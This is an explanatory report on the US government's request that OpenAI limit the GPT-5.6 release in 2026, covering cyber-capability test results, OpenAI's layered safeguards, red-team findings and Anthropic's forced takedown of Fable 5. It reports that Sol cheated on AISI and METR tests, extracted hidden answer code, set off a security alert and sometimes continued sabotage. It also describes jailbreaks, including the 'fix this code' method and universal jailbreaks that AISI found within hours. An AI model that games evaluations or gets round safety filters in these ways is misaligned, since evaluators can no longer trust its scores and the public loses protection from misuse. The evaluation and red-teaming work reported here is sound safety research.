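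The limited stage was also the government's idea, whereas under the order a developer would opt into it. Altman wrote in a post on launch day, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". His statement is stronger than OpenAI's announcement, which also gave the company's own safety reasons for a phased release. It suggests that without the request, most customers would have had at least some of the GPT-5.6 models on 26 June.

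Officials did not need the June order to ask OpenAI to wait, because anyone in government may make such a request of a company. The order neither authorised nor prohibited it. OpenAI also waited for the government's agreement before general release, which nothing in Section 3 requires. A defender of the White House could argue that "early access" for some organisations implies a wait for others, so officials were only asking OpenAI to follow the planned procedure ahead of time. That would account for giving some organisations access first, but not for making general release depend on the government's agreement.

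The improvised procedure was at least quicker for OpenAI than waiting for the official one. If the agencies had finished on 1 August and OpenAI had then given the government the full 30 days, the trusted partners would have received GPT-5.6 on 31 August, and the public would have received it later.

No official is publicly known to have designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model. On the day of the general release, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the term as one the agencies had to define by 1 August. A later secret designation is possible, because the test process is classified and the White House has not published the framework it finished in August. But anyone could use the models by then, so early access for the government would have served no purpose. In June, the case for treating GPT-5.6 as dangerous had to rest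 on other evidence of what it could do in a cyberattack.

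## What could the three models do in a cyberattack?

OpenAI's safety scheme has two danger levels, High and the more serious Critical, and it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cyber capability. In tests, Sol was much better at turning known flaws into exploits than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already sold, but perhaps only slightly better at breaking into real products. Terra did somewhat better than GPT-5.5, and Luna mostly did worse. Later models have scored higher, and in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for one of them, GPT-6 Astra.

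### High and Critical

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards, gives the definitions for cybersecurity. A model rated High "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems whose owners have taken steps to resist attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

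A Critical model meets one of two harder conditions. It can either find zero-days of every severity level and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI has described High models as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical models as those that could open unprecedented new ones. Neither rating forbids a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may deploy a High model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI writes and applies these rules itself. By August it was rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*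 (2026).

Before June, OpenAI had given a High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and had put all three on sale. In June, it gave the rating to its cheaper models for the first time. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that no smaller, faster member of a model family had previously reached High in any category.

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

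OpenAI tested whether Sol was Critical by having it search for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software. In this test, called VulnLMP, Sol had the source code, tools for building and testing the software, and enough computing power to follow many leads at once for days. OpenAI's June announcement named two of the targets: Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser.

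Making a program crash counted only as a lead, since many crashes are of no use to an attacker. To get more credit, Sol had to produce a reproducible result, and a separate system had to confirm that the flaw gave an attacker some real power.

Sol found credible flaws in the way hardened programs handled memory. In some cases it also produced exploitation primitives, the building blocks of an exploit, including for one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program. Sol had no trouble searching widely, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement in developing exploits, including about which leads deserved a long effort.

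OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna as well, because they are smaller and scored lower on other tests, such as the company's hacking challenges. This inference is reasonable, since if the strongest of three related models can't finish an exploit, the weaker two probably can't either. But it means the conclusion about all three rests on Sol's failure in one set of trials.

Sol might have succeeded with more computing power or better tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, has found that AI agents' measured abilities change when testers raise the limit on computing power. OpenAI did use a lot of computing power, so Sol's failure is more informative than a failure in a quick trial would have been.

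The Critical definition also leaves out a common kind of attacker, the skilled person who uses a model as an assistant, because its first condition requires the model to work without human help. Sol lacked judgement about which leads to pursue, but an experienced hacker could supply that. A model can therefore be very useful to such a person and still fall short of Critical. Mowshowitz agreed with the idea behind the threshold but thought it was a little too high, and he guessed that Anthropic's Mythos would have met it.

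### Tests of separate skills

OpenAI ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the models gave in the tests. The table shows the results OpenAI published in July.

| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Solve competition puzzles | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser code | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
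| ExploitBench | Make progress towards an exploit | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | Finish a working exploit | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

The hacking challenges come from "capture the flag" contests, in which a competitor proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI chose 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. All three new models passed the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Sol scored 96.7%, so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

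OpenAI's second test for the High level was CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. The company ran 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical trouble with the others, and found that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones.

SEC-Bench Pro tests how well a model can find software flaws. It uses 183 past vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, which run the code in web pages. The model gets an old version of the engine, the general type of flaw, and directions to the relevant files, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Sol solved about 130 of the 183, and GPT-5.5 about 84.

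ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw. It covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. A full exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target. The test divides progress towards a full exploit into 16 milestones, and a model earns credit for each one it reaches in any of five attempts. The target is V8 alone, without the other defences of a complete browser.

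ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn each of 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system into a finished exploit, with no credit for partial progress. OpenAI's table compares Sol's score after six hours with GPT-5.5's after two, which makes Sol look more than twice as good. With a two-hour limit for both, Sol scored 24.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 15.1%. The improvement is still large, and with 869 tasks it is very unlikely to be luck.

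### Attacks on real products

Irregular, a company that tests how AI models could be used in cyberattacks, based its FrontierCyber test on current products that anyone can buy or download. The test has no planted flaws and no intended solution. The model gets a goal, such as reading restricted data, and has to find its own way past the product's normal defences.

| Difficulty | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
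| Easy | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| Medium | 10 of 77 | 5 of 80 |
| Hard | 4 of 67 | 3 of 69 |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 11 of 205 (5.4%) |

Sol's success rate was nearly twice as high, but both models failed more than nine in ten challenges, so the comparison depends on a few successes. If the models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large by luck alone would be about 0.10 by a standard approximation, or about 0.13 by Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts. Researchers commonly want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05. The results therefore suggest an improvement but do not establish one. A challenge-by-challenge comparison might settle the matter, but the published totals do not allow it.

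Irregular's other two tests showed even smaller differences between Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved. Its average success rate was 28%, about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. Both models solved all 22 of the shorter challenges at least once. On those, Sol scored 56% for avoiding detection, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5, and 98% for attacking networks, compared with 100%.

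Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* described Sol as "slightly stronger than GPT-5.5", while OpenAI's summary of the same work described it as "on-par or slightly stronger". Irregular added that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the vulnerabilities, and that each success cost about the same with Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, but it was still very capable. It found a zero-day in a widely used database that let a user with read-only access take over the whole database. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another zero-day, in several current phones from a major manufacturer, let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular reported all the flaws to the companies or projects responsible.

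In a third case, Sol exploited a flaw that the software's developers had fixed in their own copy of the code 55 minutes before the test began. It succeeded about five hours after the fix, but users did not receive the fixed version for another four days. Attackers with a model like this could exploit a flaw before even a careful organisation had an update to install.

These successes come close to meeting OpenAI's first condition for Critical, since Sol found and exploited zero-days in real systems. They fall short because the condition requires exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and Sol solved only 4 of 67 hard challenges and none of the elite ones. The rating depends on how one interprets "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI has not published a number for either.

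### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tested Sol before its public release. AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

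According to OpenAI's system card, Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the FrontierCyber result, but the p-value from Fisher's exact test is about 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. The normal approximation gives 0.025 but is unreliable with so few attempts. The 95% confidence interval for Sol's success rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

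The comparison is sensitive to the result of a single attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 had 3 completions in 10 attempts. Comparing that result with Sol's 7 completions gives a p-value of about 0.18.

In AISI's other tests, Sol also led by margins that could be due to chance. On expert-level hacking tasks, Sol scored 95% (with a margin of error of about 10 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 85% (about 12 points). Neither model completed Doing Life, a 23-step simulation with antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1 of 10. No single test was large enough to prove that Sol was better than GPT-5.5, but it probably was, because it led in all three of AISI's comparisons and in most of Irregular's.

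AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if someone had already given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI warned that its simulations are much simpler and smaller than real company networks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that one of these simulations, The Last Ones, has no defenders who respond to an attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

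The public knows AISI's findings on Sol mainly through OpenAI's summary, because AISI does not list a separate report on GPT-5.6's cyber abilities. OpenAI did disclose that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

### METR's inconclusive estimate

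Cheating was a bigger problem in an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own. METR's tasks involve software work rather than attacks. They are only indirectly relevant to hacking, because a long attack also requires a model to carry out a plan with many steps.

METR expresses its results as a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can run.

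METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The confidence interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

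METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might come from training Sol to follow instructions better and persist longer. If so, this is a concern because persistence and a readiness to get round restrictions are useful in a cyberattack.

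METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. It also concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework. It did not rate Sol on cybersecurity, which is a separate category in the framework.

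METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. It said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was encouraged that OpenAI had caught Sol's misbehaviour and shared reports of it, but warned that a future model that appeared better behaved might simply have learned to avoid detection.

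### Was Sol "Mythos-like"?

Axios's source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The best support for this claim comes from ExploitBench, where Sol scored 73.5%, far above GPT-5.5's 47.9%. Sol was almost level with Mythos Preview at 74.2% and not far behind the later Mythos 5 at 78%. OpenAI said in June that Sol had matched Mythos Preview with about a third as much output. On AISI's simulated network, Sol completed 7 of 10 attempts, similar to the 6 in 10 that AISI reported for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

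But people had said much the same of GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that in AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack 3 times in 10 and GPT-5.5 twice. Simon Willison (2026), summarizing the same findings on 30 April, had already called the two models comparable. If being comparable to Mythos in April was reason enough to hold a model back, the government should have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.5 two months earlier. A better argument for the GPT-5.6 request is that Mythos had since improved and Sol had kept up with it, while GPT-5.5 had not.

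The ExploitBench comparison is also limited because the test gives credit for partial progress, so two models with similar scores may finish very different numbers of exploits. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, scored 32% in UK AISI and CAISI's tests without finishing an exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models finished about 20 on average. OpenAI's published percentages don't show how many Sol finished.

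Outside readers of the results disagreed about how close Sol came to Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that it was about a third of the way there from existing models, because he thought Mythos was especially good at completing whole attacks. The newsletter post *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* argued from OpenAI's chart that Sol might have equalled or passed Mythos 5 with a larger budget, because its score was still climbing when the test ended.

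Irregular's "slightly stronger" and the source's "Mythos-like" probably differ because the tests measure different things. Sol improved greatly on ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and its fix, and on SEC-Bench Pro, which shows it roughly where to look. On FrontierCyber, which gives it only a product and a goal, the gain was small and uncertain. This fits the VulnLMP result, where Sol's weakness was choosing what to pursue.

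"Mythos-like" was therefore a fair description of Sol's skill at exploiting known flaws. Officials had good reason to care about that skill, since many organisations are slow to install security updates. The evidence that Sol was Mythos-like is much weaker for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, the skill that had caused the alarm in April. Sol could do some of this, but so could GPT-5.5.

### The case for holding back Terra and Luna

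Terra beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests in OpenAI's table, by 3.7 points on the hacking challenges and 11.9 on SEC-Bench Pro. On ExploitBench, the best available comparison with Mythos, Terra was 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and more than 20 points behind Mythos Preview. An attacker who already had GPT-5.5 would have gained something from Terra, but far less than from Sol.

Luna's scores were too low to call it Mythos-like. It was weaker than GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests, including ExploitBench, where it scored 33.2% against 47.9%. It did slightly better at finding flaws, with 48.9% against 45.8%.

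OpenAI's High rating for both models does not justify the limit either, since GPT-5.5 had the same rating and remained on sale. OpenAI's remark that all three models improved when they had longer to reason does not justify it, because the published scores already include that improvement, and Luna's were still mostly below GPT-5.5's.

A better argument is that Luna cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about five attempts with Luna for the price of one with GPT-5.5, if each used the same number of tokens. Luna scored 12.4% on ExploitGym. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 48% of the time, compared with 15.1% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The real advantage would be smaller, because a model that fails at a hard task once will often fail again. Still, being able to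 afford more attempts matters in hacking, because one success may be enough.

The same argument would apply to any cheap model with moderate skill, and nothing public shows that officials made it. They may have had their own results or doubted the new safeguards, which all three models shared in some form. It may also have been simpler to hold back the whole family than to argue about each model. Based on the published scores, the case for limiting Sol was reasonable, but it was weak for Terra and almost nonexistent for Luna.

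## What was tested during the preview, and how did it end?

The preview lasted 13 days, then OpenAI released all three models to everyone. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, examined GPT-5.6 during the preview but has published nothing about it. Outside testers found ways past the safeguards, and OpenAI worked to block the ones they reported. The models themselves seem to have stayed the same.

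### From 26 June to 9 July

OpenAI had planned to add partners in the week after the launch, but the only public count is the original one of about 20, so it is unclear how far access widened before the general release.

Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported on 8 July that the government had eased restrictions the week before on Fable and Mythos, models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

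The main account of how the preview ended, Axios' *Scoop* of 7 July, relies on one unnamed source. According to this source, CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI met with officials. The company also sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed there in case the government had questions. The source said the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official disputed that description.

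OpenAI announced late that night that it would release the models on Thursday. A post on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the time as 10am Pacific. On 9 July the models became available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

The reported go-ahead came eleven days after the preview began. Two weekends and the Independence Day holiday left only about six working days for testing. CAISI may have started testing earlier, since OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and Axios called these tests "additional". The whole preview took almost exactly the couple of weeks that Altman had predicted to his staff. Either the tests revealed nothing that alarmed officials, or OpenAI could fix any problems within days.

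### What CAISI did, and why so little is public

The public doesn't know which of the three models CAISI tested, what it found or what result would have counted as a failure. The public also doesn't know whether CAISI tested the models with their safeguards on. That kind of test would show how hard the safeguards are to get past. Axios' source said in June that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate, which would call for such a test.

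OpenAI published a system card on 26 June and an updated one on 9 July, but neither contains results from CAISI. The July card has four sections on tests by CAISI's British counterpart, AISI. The public therefore knows much more about the British government's findings than the US government's.

One possible reason is that, according to a 9 June Wall Street Journal report citing unnamed sources, administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

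Members of both parties took the report seriously. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, whose White House offices had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the release. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In August, Democratic representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain by 1 September why CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports" (Khanna, 2026).

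Both letters rely on press reports, so neither confirms the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also treats it as fact, and adds that in May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

If there was a pause, it was either short or limited to American models. CAISI finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, the day before the GPT-5.6 release, and published the full report no earlier than 17 July, the date of a share price valuation in it. Later in July, AISI published its joint assessment with CAISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's list of CAISI news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, but nothing on GPT-5.6. CAISI may have withheld some findings even on Chinese models, since Khanna complained that it refused to publish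 those on how the models manipulate content.

The pause probably happened, but it may not explain the lack of published results for GPT-5.6. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but NIST lists only a few published assessments, most of them about Chinese models. CAISI might well have kept its GPT-5.6 results private without being ordered to.

### The safeguards OpenAI wanted to try out

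OpenAI also used the preview to test its new safeguards. These work in layers, so if a request gets past one, the next may still block it.

The first layer is in the model itself. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse to help with tasks such as spreading advanced malware or attacking someone else's live system, while still helping with debugging, code review and security education. On cyber prompts drawn from real use, Sol scored 0.981 in OpenAI's refusal tests, compared with 0.928 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, as in the company's similar tests, unacceptable answers fell from about 7% to about 2%.

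Automatic filters run while the model writes its answer. A fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower AI model compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and can block it.

Sol and Terra also have a new type of filter that monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers the model uses to compute each piece of text. When the filter detects a pattern suggesting that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check has assessed the content. The answer then either continues or ends. Luna, the weakest of the three models, does not have this filter.

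OpenAI also reviews whole accounts, because one conversation often isn't enough to tell a defender from an attacker. If someone repeatedly tries to link exploits together, OpenAI may watch their account more closely, restrict it or ban it. Businesses that use the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

OpenAI loosens the filters for vetted defenders in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

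The preview tested some of these layers poorly. Its participants were about 20 known organisations whose names the government had seen, so few were likely to attempt a crime. They could tell OpenAI how often the filters blocked legitimate work, but not how well the filters stopped attackers. The preview also excluded ChatGPT, so OpenAI learned nothing from it about the app's users.

### What OpenAI's numbers measure

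Evidence about attackers had to come from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned.

A serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. If a filter misses one harmful step in five, and each miss is independent, the chance of getting ten steps in a row past it is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. With a universal jailbreak, the misses are no longer independent, because whatever worked on the first step will probably work on the rest.

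OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models, and OpenAI counted the hours in units of the A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The total equals about 1,000 A100s running continuously for a month.

The number measures effort and is weak evidence of how safe the result was. OpenAI did publish one outcome, for the best jailbreak from the search. With the blocking off, the jailbreak let Sol complete 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the blocking on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after OpenAI made changes. This shows that OpenAI could defend against an attack it had already studied, but not how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

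OpenAI also reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The company did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 1 to 10 blocked requests per 1,000 harmful ones, or from 90 to 900.

Most of the tenfold increase in what the safeguards stop is probably borderline activity that OpenAI used to allow, rather than clearly harmful requests, and some of it will be honest security work. If the old safeguards already stopped more than a tenth of the clearly harmful requests, the new ones could not stop ten times as many. The old safeguards very likely did stop more than a tenth, because OpenAI found that its new reasoning filter performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

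In a test of difficult cases reported in the July card, OpenAI's filters were clearly weaker in cybersecurity, the subject that worried the government, than in biology. They caught 80.6% of the cyber examples they should have caught, compared with 94.8% in biology. This doesn't mean that one attack in five succeeds, because OpenAI chose hard examples and an attack also has to get past the other layers.

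### What outside testers found

Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and worked for over a month. OpenAI gave them more information than a real attacker would have, including immediate feedback on how the filters classified each attempt. The company reported it had dealt with all their findings before the July launch.

AISI had similar access, and its results were worse for OpenAI. In every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

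The expert testing is the most informative public evidence about the safeguards, because the testers were skilled and free to change their approach. They also had inside information, which makes it hard to say how long a criminal would need. But even after OpenAI had used 700,000 GPU hours to look for the same kind of weakness, experts were finding new examples in an afternoon or so of work.

An outside test of the biology safeguards was also disappointing. After the limited release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave Sol a mixture of harmless and high-risk prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI's July card describes SecureBio's tests of Sol's biology knowledge but leaves out this result.

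### The price of strict filters

A stricter filter stops more attackers but also more defenders, since both often make the same requests. OpenAI warned preview customers that the safeguards might block legitimate work and that some answers would take longer while the system checked them.

Because honest users greatly outnumber attackers, even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 80% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It will block 80 malicious requests and 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks will be mistakes. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones for cybersecurity. For biology, it reported that Sol avoided needless refusals in 98.9% of harmless test cases.

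In June OpenAI hoped feedback from the preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. In July it called its approach "more conservative" and accepted that the safeguards would cause friction for harmless users, though it promised to keep reducing that friction. AISI's jailbreaks may have prompted this caution, since OpenAI linked it to the need to strengthen the system against attackers who adapt.

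Users whose requests were blocked in ChatGPT or Codex could easily retry them on a less capable model. That is good enough for someone whose ordinary programming question looked suspicious, but less useful to a defender with a hard problem, who may have chosen Sol because weaker models had failed. Defenders could also apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which takes more effort but lets them keep using the stronger model.

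### The two system cards compared

OpenAI promised to update its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at general release. The table shows how the two versions differ.

| Subject | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Danger rating for cybersecurity | High for all three models | Unchanged |
| Automated red teaming | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Unchanged |
| Hard cyber cases caught by the filters | 81.6% | 80.6% |
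| Same test, judging only the user's request | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Same test, judging only the model's answer | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Hard biology cases caught by the filters | 94.8% | Unchanged |
| Tenfold increase in blocking | Not mentioned | Added |
| Retrying on a less capable model | Not mentioned | Added |
| Private red teams | Mentioned in general terms | Four organisations, with dates and methods |
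| AISI's tests | None | Cyber skills, safeguards, sabotage and monitoring |
| CAISI's tests | None | None |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Identity checks | Also stronger account security for individuals, and limits on high-risk organisations and places |
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |

The filters' results on cyber cases barely changed. The filters got better at recognising dangerous requests and slightly worse at recognising dangerous answers, and the overall score fell by one percentage point. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples, so these differences could be due to chance. The verdict on the safeguards was still upgraded, so the upgrade must have been based on something else, such as the fixes for reported jailbreaks.

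Most of the new material comes from AISI, which tested cyber skills and safeguards and also looked at whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage when Sol started a task from scratch. When AISI placed Sol in the middle of a task where sabotage was already under way, Sol actively continued it about 1% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.5. AISI also found that a monitor could detect Sol's misbehaviour more reliably by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions.

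OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims. In the June card, it said it supported broad access because models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In the July version of that passage, it changed the quoted words to "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The new wording doesn't rule out successful attacks on poorly defended targets. Between the two versions, AISI had reported that Sol could probably carry out such attacks on small company networks. OpenAI left the original claim in the introduction to the July card.

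### Did the preview change the product or only the date?

The preview mostly changed the release date. The scores for the hacking challenges and the biology tests are identical in both system cards, so the public probably got the same models that the partners had. OpenAI may have adjusted the models slightly without repeating the tests, but a change large enough to matter would have been a good reason to repeat them.

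OpenAI blocked particular jailbreaks, and individual defenders now had to turn on stronger account security to keep their access to the most capable cyber models. These changes improved the safeguards, but the improvements were small compared with the weakness that AISI expected to remain.

It is harder to say which of them resulted from the government's request. The private red teams started work on 3 June and would presumably have finished it without the request. OpenAI also planned to keep testing after the release and to fix jailbreaks as people reported them, so if it had launched earlier, it would have made some of the same repairs while the public was using the models.

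Altman gave the government more credit. Smillie reported that he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. Some of these may have concerned the release plan, and neither system card attributes any change to the government. There is no public evidence that CAISI found a serious problem, though it may have found one that OpenAI fixed without disclosing it.

AISI could show how much the safeguards improved by publishing how long its testers needed to find a jailbreak in the first and last rounds. In its summary, OpenAI says only that the testers often needed hours.

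## Was OpenAI free to refuse?

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, because no law or order required it to limit GPT-5.6. But it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had resisted a request to withdraw a model, and the Commerce Department forced the model offline the same day. No official is publicly known to have threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, and without a clear threat the company would have had a weak case in court.

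### How Anthropic lost two models in a day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

The government knew the launch of Fable 5 was coming, according to accounts from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic told officials about the launch several times and they did not object. A person close to Anthropic went further in a report carried by Dawn, saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

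On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method, drawing on a review by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to examine Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, which required finding the flaws. In one case, according to Anthropic, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

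Friday 12 June went as follows, according to Axios and Anthropic.

- In the early hours, officials spent a long time trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
- At 1pm Eastern time, the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat. Anthropic's source said officials gave no further details.
- At 5:21pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls.
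- By about 10pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and how well officials explained it. But in both versions, officials first tried to get Anthropic to act without an order, and issued one within hours when that failed.

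News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply, and the export control statute allows up to 20 years in prison for a person who wilfully breaks the rules. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

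### The security experts' objections

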